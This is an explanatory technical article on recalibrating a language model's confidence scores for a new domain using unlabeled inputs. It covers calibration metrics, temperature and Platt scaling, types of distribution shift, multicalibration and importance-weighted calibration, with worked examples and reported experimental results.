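# Recalibrating a model's confidence for a new domain from unlabeled inputs

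## Confidence, calibration and what a new domain changes

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a language model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Many models are not well calibrated. The usual fix is a calibrator, a function fitted after training that maps the model's confidence to a probability of being correct. Fitting one requires examples that someone has graded as right or wrong.

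Those grades cover a particular kind of question. Suppose a hospital has graded a model's answers to general medical questions and now wants to use the model for questions about drug interactions. Many new questions arrive every day, but no pharmacist has had time to grade the answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, likewise note that grading takes expertise in fields like mathematics and diagnosis, while ungraded questions accumulate in ordinary use. The domain with graded examples is called the source domain, and the new one, which has inputs but no grades, is the target domain. The problem is how much those ungraded inputs can help build a calibrator that works in the target domain.

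### Where the confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a model's estimate, before recalibration, of how likely its answer is to be correct. Several methods produce this score, and they give different values.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so one can show it a multiple-choice question with lettered options and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The largest is the model's confidence in that option. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models trained only to predict text were well calibrated in this format across a wide range of tests. For a free-text answer, the equivalent is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product shrinks with length, since five tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.59, so researchers often use the geometric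 mean instead, which here is 0.9.

Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities, but users can still ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered each question with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. Stated probabilities can be better calibrated than scores based on agreement between sampled answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's stated probabilities on trivia questions had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for a score based on how often ten sampled answers agreed.

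Another way to get a confidence score is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is right, and take the probability that the next token is "Yes" (or "True"). Kadavath and colleagues found that this self-check was poorly calibrated when the prompt included no worked examples, with typical scores clustered near 50%, and considerably better calibrated when it included some. An LLM judge, a separate language model that marks the first model's answers, gives the same kind of score.

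All of these depend on wording. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text in front of the answer. Replacing a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer raised the average token score from 0.149 to 0.732. A calibrator carried to a new domain therefore needs the same prompt and the same way of reading the score. Otherwise it receives a different kind of number from the one it was made for, regardless of how the new domain affects the scores.

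### Measuring calibration

Write S for the confidence score and Y for the grade, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reliability curve is the actual rate of correct answers at each level of confidence, P(Y = 1 | S = s). Perfect calibration means that this curve is the diagonal:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every s.

The model is overconfident where the curve runs below the diagonal and underconfident where it runs above. The probability in the formula is over the inputs of a particular domain, so the same model can have a different reliability curve in another domain.

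Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the curve down to one number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. ECE is easy to interpret but can be misleading. It depends on the choice of bins, and it would be zero if the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6, its overall accuracy, even though those confidences wouldn't help users decide which answers to trust.

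The Brier score and log loss are harder to game:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probability minimizes them on average. In the example, the raw scores have a Brier score of 0.225. The constant 0.6 does worse, at 0.240, despite its perfect ECE, and the corrected scores of 0.8 and 0.4 do best, at 0.200. Log loss differs mostly in how it treats confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 adds at most 1 to the total under the Brier score but 4.6 under log loss, which grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1.

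A useful baseline for four-option questions is guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence every time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Developers rarely publish such figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. Whoever deploys a model generally has to measure its calibration themselves, and every measure above requires graded answers.

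### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The most common calibrator has a single parameter. Before a model outputs probabilities it computes a raw number zₖ, called a logit, for each option k. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities toward 1/K, where K is the number of options, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The option with the largest logit remains the most probable either way, so the answers and the accuracy don't change. To choose T, one keeps the model fixed and searches for the value that gives the lowest log loss on graded examples not used in training. The search takes a fraction of a second.

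Temperature scaling works surprisingly well for such a crude method. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared it with several more flexible methods on image and text classifiers, and on one image classifier it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It can also work on language models. Kadavath and colleagues had a model that looked very poorly calibrated after training on human feedback, and setting T to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests.

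When the only thing available is a single score, such as a stated number, the calibrator works on the logit of the score, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which undoes the logit, the two standard forms are:

Temperature scaling: q = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: q = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b to the graded examples, again by minimizing log loss. The intercept allows corrections that temperature scaling can't make. In the earlier example, 0.9 should have been 0.8 and 0.6 should have been 0.4. No temperature can make the second correction, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive, so 0.6 stays above 0.5. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.81 makes both corrections. However, it has a second parameter to estimate, which is a drawback when graded examples are few.

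Guo and colleagues state that all this assumes the examples used for fitting and those seen later come from the same distribution. Desai and Durrett (2020) show in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* what can happen when they don't. They trained BERT, an early language model, to pick the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The best temperature on the original test was 0.99, which leaves confidence almost unchanged. On a harder version of the same task, the best temperature was 3.61, and using the one fitted on the original test left an ECE of 12.8%.

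### Good ranking is not good calibration

A score can rank correct answers above wrong ones and still be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect separation. If every correct answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one gets 0.98, the AUROC is 1, even though the wrong answers are all given a 98% probability of being correct.

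*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing calibrator g leaves AUROC unchanged in every domain. AUROC depends only on how pairs of scores compare, and g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂. The single-score form of temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive. A high AUROC in the target domain is therefore no evidence that a transferred calibrator still works there.

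A calibrator of this kind only rescales the score, so it also cannot help when the score no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, roughly chance, on biomedical questions far harder than the earlier ones.

For multiple-choice questions, dividing all of a question's logits by T keeps its options in the same order, but it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose one question has option probabilities 0.60, 0.39, 0.005 and 0.005, and another has 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13. Confidence is slightly higher on the second question at first. At T = 2, the top probabilities fall to about 0.50 and 0.42, so confidence is higher on the first.

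### Three ways a domain can differ

The data at hand are lopsided. Each source example comes with an input x, a score s and a grade y. Each target example has only x and s. From the target data one can see that the questions have become longer, say, or that the average confidence has dropped from 0.8 to 0.7. Whether accuracy dropped by the same amount is exactly what the missing grades would tell. To get any further one has to assume something about what changed and what stayed put, and there are three standard assumptions. (Below, P_s is the distribution in the source and P_t the one in the target.)

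**Covariate shift** means that the distribution of inputs changes, while the probability of being correct on any given input stays the same: P_t(x) ≠ P_s(x), but P_t(y | x) = P_s(y | x). For example, a homework helper gets mostly arithmetic questions in September and mostly history questions in May, but its chance of answering any particular question correctly stays the same.

**Label shift** means that the share of each label changes while the inputs within each label stay distributed as before, that is, P_t(y) ≠ P_s(y) but P_t(x | y) = P_s(x | y). Here the label can be the grade, or the true answer to the question. Suppose people describe their symptoms to an assistant and ask whether they have the flu. During an outbreak more of them do, but those with flu describe the same symptoms as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift in cases like this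 one, where the label causes the input. If 10% of the people asking have the flu, and a certain description leaves a 20% chance of it, then "no" is right 80% of the time. If the share with flu rises to 30%, then by Bayes' rule "no" to the same description is right only about 51% of the time.

**Conditional shift** means that the probability of being correct changes for the same input: P_t(y | x) ≠ P_s(y | x). For example, if the price of a first-class stamp goes up, a model asked what one costs will give the same answer with the same confidence as before, but the answer will now be wrong. The definition used here also covers different inputs that look the same in the representation a method uses. The text "What is the speed limit in town?" is the same whether the person asking is in Britain or in France, but the correct answer is different.

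Names for these shifts vary between fields. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses "concept shift" for a change in the relation between input and label. Its example is a lung pattern on chest X-rays that might have meant bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses "conditional probability shift" for a narrower case than conditional shift as defined above, in which the probability of the label given some of the features changes, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those features stays the same.

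Ungraded inputs can show that the mix of questions has changed, and under covariate shift one can in principle correct for this by giving more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. They may not show that the price of a stamp has changed, because the questions can stay the same when the correct answer changes.

Covariate shift alone can ruin a calibrator, though, even when the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Pampari and Ermon (2020) showed this with a small artificial example in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*. They scattered source and target points over a plane in two differently shaped clouds. Each point was labeled positive or negative, with a probability that depended only on its horizontal position, by the same rule in both domains. They then trained a small neural network on a limited source sample, so that its probabilities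 were noticeably off, and corrected them using labeled source points and isotonic regression, a calibrator that can fit any rising step function.

The correction worked on the source, where 70 to 80% of the points with a calibrated probability between 0.7 and 0.8 of being positive were positive. On the target, nearly 100% of the points in that band were positive. Pampari and Ermon also found that the source-fitted calibrator could leave the network worse calibrated on the target than using no calibrator. A network that had learned the true rule would have been calibrated on both the source and the target, so the miscalibration required both an imperfect model and a new mix of inputs.

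## Why a new mix of questions can break a calibrator

In Pampari and Ermon's artificial example, the calibrator failed on the target because points in the same band of calibrated probabilities had different chances of being positive, and the target had more of the points with higher chances. A language model can likewise give easy and hard questions similar scores.

### Accuracy at a score is an average

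In any domain, accuracy at score s is an average over the inputs that receive that score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | x) · P(x | S = s)

The first factor is the probability of a correct answer on input x. The second is the share of x among the inputs with score s. Under covariate shift, the first factor is the same in both domains, but the second can change, which can change the average.

Take the homework helper again, and call arithmetic questions type A and history questions type B. The model gets 90% of type A right and 50% of type B, but gives every answer a confidence of 0.85. The source is 80% A and 20% B, so accuracy there is

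0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82,

and a calibrator fitted on the source maps 0.85 to 0.82. The target is 30% A and 70% B, which gives

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62.

The calibrator still outputs 0.82. Its ECE has risen from zero to 0.20, although the model is just as good at arithmetic and history as before. If the target were all type A, accuracy would be 0.90, and the calibrator would make the confidence worse by lowering the raw score from 0.85 to 0.82.

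If the model instead got 82% of both types right, accuracy would be 0.82 for any mix, and the calibrator would work in both domains. With two types, the change in accuracy at a given score is the change in type A's share of the questions with that score, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the types. In the original example, that is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20. If either factor is zero, accuracy at that score stays the same. For example, if type A always scored 0.9 and type B always scored 0.5, no score would contain both types, so changing the overall mix wouldn't affect accuracy at either score.

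*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a very similar case in real data, using answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. After the scores were calibrated by topic, computer-security answers with a confidence of 70 to 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, which is a close match. But in some of these cases, the reasoning the model wrote before answering included more than one serious candidate. Accuracy was 50.0% in those cases and 90.6% in the rest, though average confidence was almost the same (75.6% and 76.4%). The sample is small, at about 87 answers as inferred from the percentages. Still, if such cases made up 70% of this confidence band in a new batch of security questions, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, accuracy in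 the band would drop to about 62%.

### When a new mix does no harm

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work out exactly when the reliability curve stays put. Under covariate shift, accuracy at score s is the same in both domains if and only if

E_s[ P(Y = 1 | X) | S = s ] = E_t[ P(Y = 1 | X) | S = s ],

where E_s averages over the source inputs with score s and E_t over the target inputs with score s. They call this the expectation consistency condition. In words, the source questions that receive a score of 0.85 must be as easy for the model, on average, as the target questions that receive 0.85.

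The proof takes three steps:

1. By the law of total probability, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | x, s) · P(x | s) in either domain.
2. The model computes the score from the input, so anyone who knows x gains nothing from also knowing s. P(Y = 1 | x, s) is therefore just P(Y = 1 | x), and the sum becomes the average of P(Y = 1 | X) over the inputs with score s.
3. Under covariate shift, P(Y = 1 | x) is the same function in both domains. Accuracy at s is therefore equal in the two domains exactly when the two averages are equal.

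Dong and colleagues first prove this for the probability of each label. To extend it to the probability that the model's answer is correct, they add that a fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input. If the true label's distribution given x doesn't change, then neither does the chance that the prediction matches the true label. If the model samples its answers at random, x has to include the answer as well as the question.

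Their example of a harmless shift has a single number x as the input. Source inputs follow a bell curve centered on −0.5, and target inputs follow the same curve centered on +0.5. The true probability of a positive label is 1 − 0.5|x|, and the model's score for that label is 1 − 0.25x². Both formulas give valid probabilities for x between −2 and 2. A score of 0.75 can come only from x = −1 or x = 1. About 73% of the inputs with that score are at −1 in the source, compared with about 27% in the target. The true probability is 0.5 at both points, so the rate of positives at that score is 0.5 in both domains. The rate also stays the same at every other score, because both formulas are symmetric around zero and the shift only moves inputs from one side of zero to the other.

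The model in this example is badly overconfident at 0.75, and equally so in both domains. The condition only keeps the reliability curve the same in both domains, so the calibrator must still be accurate on the source. ECE can change even when the curve doesn't, because the target may have more answers at the scores where the curve is furthest from the diagonal.

This condition is weaker than requiring the input distributions to match. If source and target inputs have the same distribution, so do the inputs at each score, and the two averages agree. But the averages can also agree when the distributions differ, as the symmetric example shows. In practice, many visible changes are harmless. For example, questions might get longer or switch from American to British spelling. If neither change is related to correctness among questions with the same score, the calibrator still works, even though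 the two sets of questions are easy to tell apart.

Large shifts usually do more harm. Dong and colleagues calibrated image classifiers on source data and tested them on target data. The ECE rose from 3.8% to 22.3% when the data changed from several styles of artwork to photographs, and from 1.5% to 55.8% when it changed from photographs to sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object.

The condition is also hard to check without grades, because its right-hand side involves the probability of a correct answer on target inputs. Dong and colleagues estimate that probability with a classifier trained on source labels and build a training loss from the estimate, so the loss is reliable only if the classifier is accurate on target inputs.

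### Separating the types

The calibrator in the homework example failed because it had one output for two types of question. No function of the score alone can fix this, since both types have the same score, 0.85. A calibrator that also takes the type as input can output 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B, which is correct for each type in the source, the target, and any other mix of the two. Averaging its outputs over the ungraded target questions also gives the correct overall accuracy, 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62.

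Using the two outputs instead of the single output of 0.82 improves the Brier score on the source too, from 0.148 to 0.122. On the target, the score falls from 0.276 to 0.202.

Fitting this calibrator requires no target data, but it does require enough graded examples of each type. Of 100 graded source questions, only about 20 would be type B, so the estimate of 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. This is a problem because most target questions are type B. The alternative is to keep a single output and reweight the source examples to fit it to one particular target.

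### Multicalibration

Real questions don't come in two neat types. They belong to many overlapping groups, and Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a question that is both high-school level and about mathematics. Multicalibration, which began as a fairness requirement, extends calibration to all such groups at once. Given a collection of groups, a score f is multicalibrated if

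P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X in g) = v, for every value v and every group g.

Ordinary calibration is the special case in which a single group contains every question. Detommaso and colleagues point out that a score can be perfectly calibrated in this weaker sense while being overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

Because groups overlap, correcting one can upset another, so the usual algorithm works by repeated patching:

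1. Round all scores to a grid.
2. For each combination of a score and a group, take the gap between accuracy and score, square it, and multiply by the share of examples in that combination.
3. Where the result is largest, shift the scores to match the accuracy.
4. Repeat until every group's error is below a chosen tolerance.

In the two-type example, the result is 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0245 for type B and 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002 for type A. The algorithm first moves B from 0.85 to 0.50 and then, if the tolerance is tight enough, moves A from 0.85 to 0.90. It always stops after a limited number of rounds. Its weakness is overfitting, because some combinations of score and group may contain only a few graded examples.

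Someone also has to supply the groups. Detommaso and colleagues cluster the prompts by meaning, or ask the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a method that needs only a list of features and uses decision trees to find the miscalibrated regions. The method is already used in production.

The link to new domains comes from Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*. They replace the groups with weighting functions c(x) and require the average of c(X) · (Y − f(X)) over the source to be close to zero for every c in some collection. Suppose the collection includes w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x), the target density of an input divided by its source density. Multiplying by w turns a source average into a target average, so under covariate shift

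E_s[ w(X) · (Y − f(X)) ] = E_t[ Y − f(X) ].

If the left side is close to zero, so is the right, which means the average prediction on the target is close to the true average. We can fit f without knowing which w will apply, as long as it is in the collection. For f to be calibrated at each score, and not just on average, the same requirement has to hold separately for each group of inputs that share a value of f. In the homework example, w takes one value on all of type A and another on all of type B, so being right about each type is enough.

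Kim and colleagues tested this on death rates in two US health surveys. Over 15 years, 27.7% of people in the source survey died, compared with 17.6% in the target survey, where respondents were younger. A standard prediction model fitted on the source survey missed the target death rate by 1.1 percentage points. Multicalibration reduced the error to 0.5 points, while reweighting the source respondents to resemble the target gave an error of 2.4 points. For people aged 18 to 24, however, multicalibration was off by 1.8 points and reweighting was almost exact.

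Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, apply the idea to using an imperfect classifier to estimate how common something is in a population. Accuracy on a new domain is the prevalence of correct answers, so it can be estimated in the same way. The standard corrections assume that the classifier's error rates are the same across populations, and they show that this assumption fails under covariate shift. In their simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states from census survey data and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries.

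### The groups have to cover what changes

Linder and colleagues also warn that the calibration data should cover the main features on which target populations may differ. In the homework example, suppose that half of the type B questions in the source are about ancient history, where the model is right 30% of the time, and half are about modern history, where it is right 70% of the time. The calibrator's 0.50 for type B is correct on the source. If 90% of the target's history questions are about ancient history, accuracy on type B falls to 0.34, but a calibrator that separates only arithmetic from history still gives 0.50, which is 16 points too high.

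Kim and colleagues found a version of this when they simulated shifts in a survey about voting. Multicalibration based on decision trees gave small errors when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth logistic formula.

Fedorova and colleagues tried the same thing with language models, moving calibrators between four question-answering benchmarks without refitting them. Calibrators that grouped questions by topic gave a worse Brier score than the raw confidence in three of the twelve transfers. The model answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA, a set of short-answer questions. A topic calibrator fitted on MMLU raised the PopQA Brier score from 0.382 to 0.468.

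Fedorova and colleagues also tried groups based on how the model had reasoned, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected itself. These groups beat the topic groups in all twelve transfers and scored 0.245 on PopQA after fitting on MMLU. They suggest that topics from one benchmark may describe another's questions poorly, while expressing uncertainty means the same thing everywhere. The same method still did better when fitted on graded PopQA answers, scoring 0.125. Moving from multiple-choice exams to short-answer questions may well change accuracy within each group, in which case no reweighting of the groups can account for the shift.

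## Reweighting the labeled source examples

The homework helper's calibrator outputs 0.82 because 80% of the graded questions are about arithmetic, but only 30% of the new questions are. Suppose each graded arithmetic question now counts as 0.375 of a question and each graded history question as 3.5. Accuracy on the source then comes to

0.8 × 0.375 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.50 = 0.62,

which is the accuracy on the target, and nobody has had to grade a target question.

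The numbers 0.375 and 3.5 are importance weights, values of the same density ratio w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x) that Kim and colleagues used for multicalibration. The weight is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for arithmetic (type A) and 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 for history (type B).

### Why the weights work

Let g be a calibrator and ℓ(g(s), y) its loss on an answer with score s and grade y, for example the log loss. The goal is to find the g with the lowest average loss on the target. Computing that average directly would take target grades, but four steps turn it into an average over the source:

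1. Write the target loss as a sum over inputs and grades (an integral if the inputs are continuous):
 E_t[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = Σₓ Σ_y P_t(x) · P_t(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y)
2. Replace P_t(y | x) with P_s(y | x). **This step uses covariate shift**:
 = Σₓ Σ_y P_t(x) · P_s(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y)
3. Multiply and divide by P_s(x). **This step needs support overlap**: P_s(x) must be above zero wherever P_t(x) is, or the division is undefined:
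 = Σₓ Σ_y [P_t(x) / P_s(x)] · P_s(x) · P_s(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y)
4. The fraction is w(x), and P_s(x) · P_s(y | x) is the source distribution, so the sum is a weighted source average:
 = E_s[ w(X) · ℓ(g(S), Y) ]

Computing the last line requires grades only for the source examples, and computing w requires none. If the covariate shift assumption fails, the formula still produces a number, but it is wrong. For instance, if the price of a stamp has gone up since the source answers were graded, the weighted loss describes a domain with the new questions and the old price.

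Afrin and Shihab point out that the identity holds for any calibrator and any loss with a finite average. With exact weights and unlimited source data, the calibrator within a given family, such as temperature scaling, that minimizes the weighted source loss therefore also minimizes the target loss.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this kind of weighting for statistical models in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Two papers extended it to calibration in 2020, one by Pampari and Ermon, who prove the identity above, and one by Park, Bastani and colleagues, *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Both estimated the weights with a domain classifier, a model that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs.

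### Weighted temperature scaling

The algorithm differs from ordinary temperature scaling only in steps 2 and 4:

1. Collect graded source examples (xᵢ, sᵢ, yᵢ) that played no part in training the model, and a set of ungraded target inputs.
2. Estimate the weight wᵢ = P_t(xᵢ) / P_s(xᵢ) of each graded source example.
3. For a candidate temperature T, compute the recalibrated scores qᵢ = σ(logit(sᵢ) / T).
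4. Compute the weighted log loss:
 L(T) = −Σᵢ wᵢ [yᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)] / Σᵢ wᵢ
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to find the T with the lowest L(T).
6. Apply that T to the scores of the target answers. The weights have done their job by now, and new target questions don't need any.

For multiple-choice questions with a logit for every option, step 3 divides all the logits by T. The loss on each question is the negative log of the probability given to the correct option.

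In a sample of 100 graded questions from the homework helper, 80 are type A, with 72 right answers, and 20 are type B, with 10 right answers. The right answers have a total weight of 72 × 0.375 + 10 × 3.5 = 62, and the wrong answers have a total weight of 8 × 0.375 + 10 × 3.5 = 38. Every answer has a score of 0.85, whose logit is 1.735, so L(T) is lowest when σ(1.735 / T) equals the weighted accuracy. Without weights, T = 1.735 / logit(0.82) ≈ 1.14. With weights, T = 1.735 / logit(0.62) ≈ 3.54, and the calibrator maps 0.85 to 0.62.

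That is correct for the target as a whole, but it is 28 points too low for arithmetic and 12 points too high for history. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give a formula that separates what a calibrator of this kind can fix from what it can't. Write m(x) for the chance of a correct answer on input x and r(s) for the accuracy at score s. Then

Brier score = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[Var(m(X) | S)] + E[(g(S) − r(S))²].

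The first term is noise that no method can remove. The second is the variation in difficulty among questions with the same confidence score, and the third is the calibrator's own error. On the homework target, these terms are 0.202, 0.034 and 0.040 for the source calibrator, for a total Brier score of 0.276. Weighting removes the third term and lowers the Brier score to 0.236. Reaching 0.202 requires a calibrator that also uses the question type.

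Step 4 can use different losses. Pampari and Ermon use the log loss, while Park and colleagues use squared error, as in the Brier score. According to *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), TransCal, another method from 2020, minimizes a weighted ECE with extra terms to correct for bias and variance. The identity doesn't apply directly to ECE, because ECE is not an average of losses on single examples, but it does apply to the accuracy and average confidence within each bin, which are ratios of such averages.

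### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binning

For **Platt scaling**, one minimizes the same weighted log loss over the slope a and the intercept b. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, which gives

Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ.

The weighted average confidence thus equals the weighted accuracy. If the weights are right, the average confidence on the target will match the target accuracy, up to sampling error, even if individual scores are off. Temperature scaling does not guarantee this. If every target question were about ancient history, where the helper is right 30% of the time, the weighted T would grow without limit and the output would end up near 0.5, whereas Platt scaling could reach 0.30.

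**Isotonic regression** finds the nondecreasing function g that minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))². The standard procedure sorts the examples by score, starts with each one as its own block, and merges any block with the next one up if the lower block has higher accuracy. A block's accuracy is the weighted average Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ over its members. Pampari and Ermon applied this to their artificial example of points on a plane with known densities. The reliability curve on the target moved close to the diagonal, and the corrected probabilities resembled those from a calibrator fitted with target labels.

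**Histogram binning** sorts the scores into fixed bins and outputs each bin's weighted accuracy, Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that unweighted binning can ensure approximate calibration for every possible data distribution, while Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't, even with unlimited graded examples. They also extend their results on binning to covariate shift.

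Dey and colleagues aim for the same curve without weights. They use the source grades to train a separate model that predicts whether an answer is correct. They then run this model on ungraded target questions and fit isotonic regression to its predictions in place of grades. In the homework example, a perfect predictor's outputs would average 0.62 over the target questions. The predictor can be wrong about individual questions, as long as its errors cancel out at each score.

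### When weights make no difference

Weighting can be a waste of effort even when the inputs have changed a lot. The weighted accuracy at score s is

E_s[wY | S = s] / E_s[w | S = s] = E_s[Y | S = s] + Cov_s(w, Y | S = s) / E_s[w | S = s].

The first term on the right is the unweighted source accuracy at that score. The second is zero unless weight and correctness are correlated among source examples with the same score.

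Suppose the shift changes only the distribution of scores. For example, the target may have more low-scoring questions, but the mix of questions at each score is the same as in the source. Then w is constant among examples with the same score s, so the covariance is zero and the reliability curve is the same in both domains. This is a special case of the expectation consistency condition of Dong and colleagues. Given enough data, a calibrator flexible enough to fit the whole curve will find it without weights, and using weights mostly adds noise.

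The reason is that the true curve is the best answer at every single score. If the accuracy at a score is r and the calibrator outputs p, its expected log loss exceeds the minimum by

r ln(r / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)),

which is never negative and is zero only when p = r. Changing how often each score occurs therefore can't make another curve better. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives this argument for prediction models in general and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira.

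This no longer holds if the calibrator is too simple to fit the curve. For example, no temperature can fully correct the earlier model, whose answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time and whose answers at 0.6 are right 40% of the time. When the answers are split evenly between the two scores, the log loss is lowest at T ≈ 1.8, which maps 0.9 to 0.77 and 0.6 to 0.56. If 90% of the target answers have a score of 0.6, the best compromise is T ≈ 5.3, which maps 0.9 to 0.60 and 0.6 to 0.52, and weighting finds it. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.81 is right at both scores, so weighting would not change it. Afrin and Shihab found the same contrast in controlled tests on language-model judges.

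A more flexible calibrator doesn't help in the homework example, where easy and hard questions get the same score. The covariance there is −0.20, so even isotonic regression needs the weights.

### The first experiments

Pampari and Ermon tested weighted Platt scaling and weighted temperature scaling on image classifiers. Their version of Platt scaling handles many classes and has more than two parameters. They compared no calibration, a calibrator fitted on the source without weights, the same calibrator fitted with weights, and one fitted on labeled target images. The last is a benchmark, since it uses the labels that are missing in practice.

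They began with shifts for which they knew the weights. From CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, they took two classes at a time and changed the ratio between them. In one case the source had a ratio of 1:4 and the target 4:1, so source images of the first class got a weight of 4 and those of the second 0.25. (Changing class ratios is label shift, but if each image clearly shows one class, the chance of each label given the image also stays the same, so it counts as covariate shift too.)

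For the other data sets, Pampari and Ermon had to estimate the weights with a domain classifier. The digits were handwritten and came from the MNIST and USPS collections. Office-31 has photos of 31 kinds of office object, taken from Amazon listings or shot with a webcam or DSLR camera. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and product photos. For the digits and Office-Home, they used image classifiers already adapted to the target with its unlabeled images.

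The table gives the ECE on the target in percent, averaged over the source–target pairs in each data set.

| Data set (pairs) | No calibration | Platt: source | Platt: weighted | Platt: target labels | Temp.: source | Temp.: weighted | Temp.: target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true weights (4) | 7.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Digits (2) | 25.8 | 19.6 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
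| Office-31 (6) | 8.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Office-Home (12) | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 3.6 |

Weighting with the true weights worked almost as well as having target labels. When the ratio shifted from 1:4 to 4:1, Platt scaling had an ECE of 16.3% without weights, 4.0% with them and 3.7% with target labels. Weighting made little difference when the ratio barely changed. For a shift from 2:5 to 3:4, weighted Platt scaling was slightly worse than no calibration, with an ECE of 2.3% compared with 1.9%.

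Pampari and Ermon also varied the conditions one at a time, using temperature scaling. As the source and target class ratios moved further apart, source calibration fell further behind calibration with target labels, while weighted calibration stayed close to it. With few labeled source examples, weighted calibration could do worse than unweighted calibration. When they added enough random noise to the true weights, weighted calibration did worse than no calibration.

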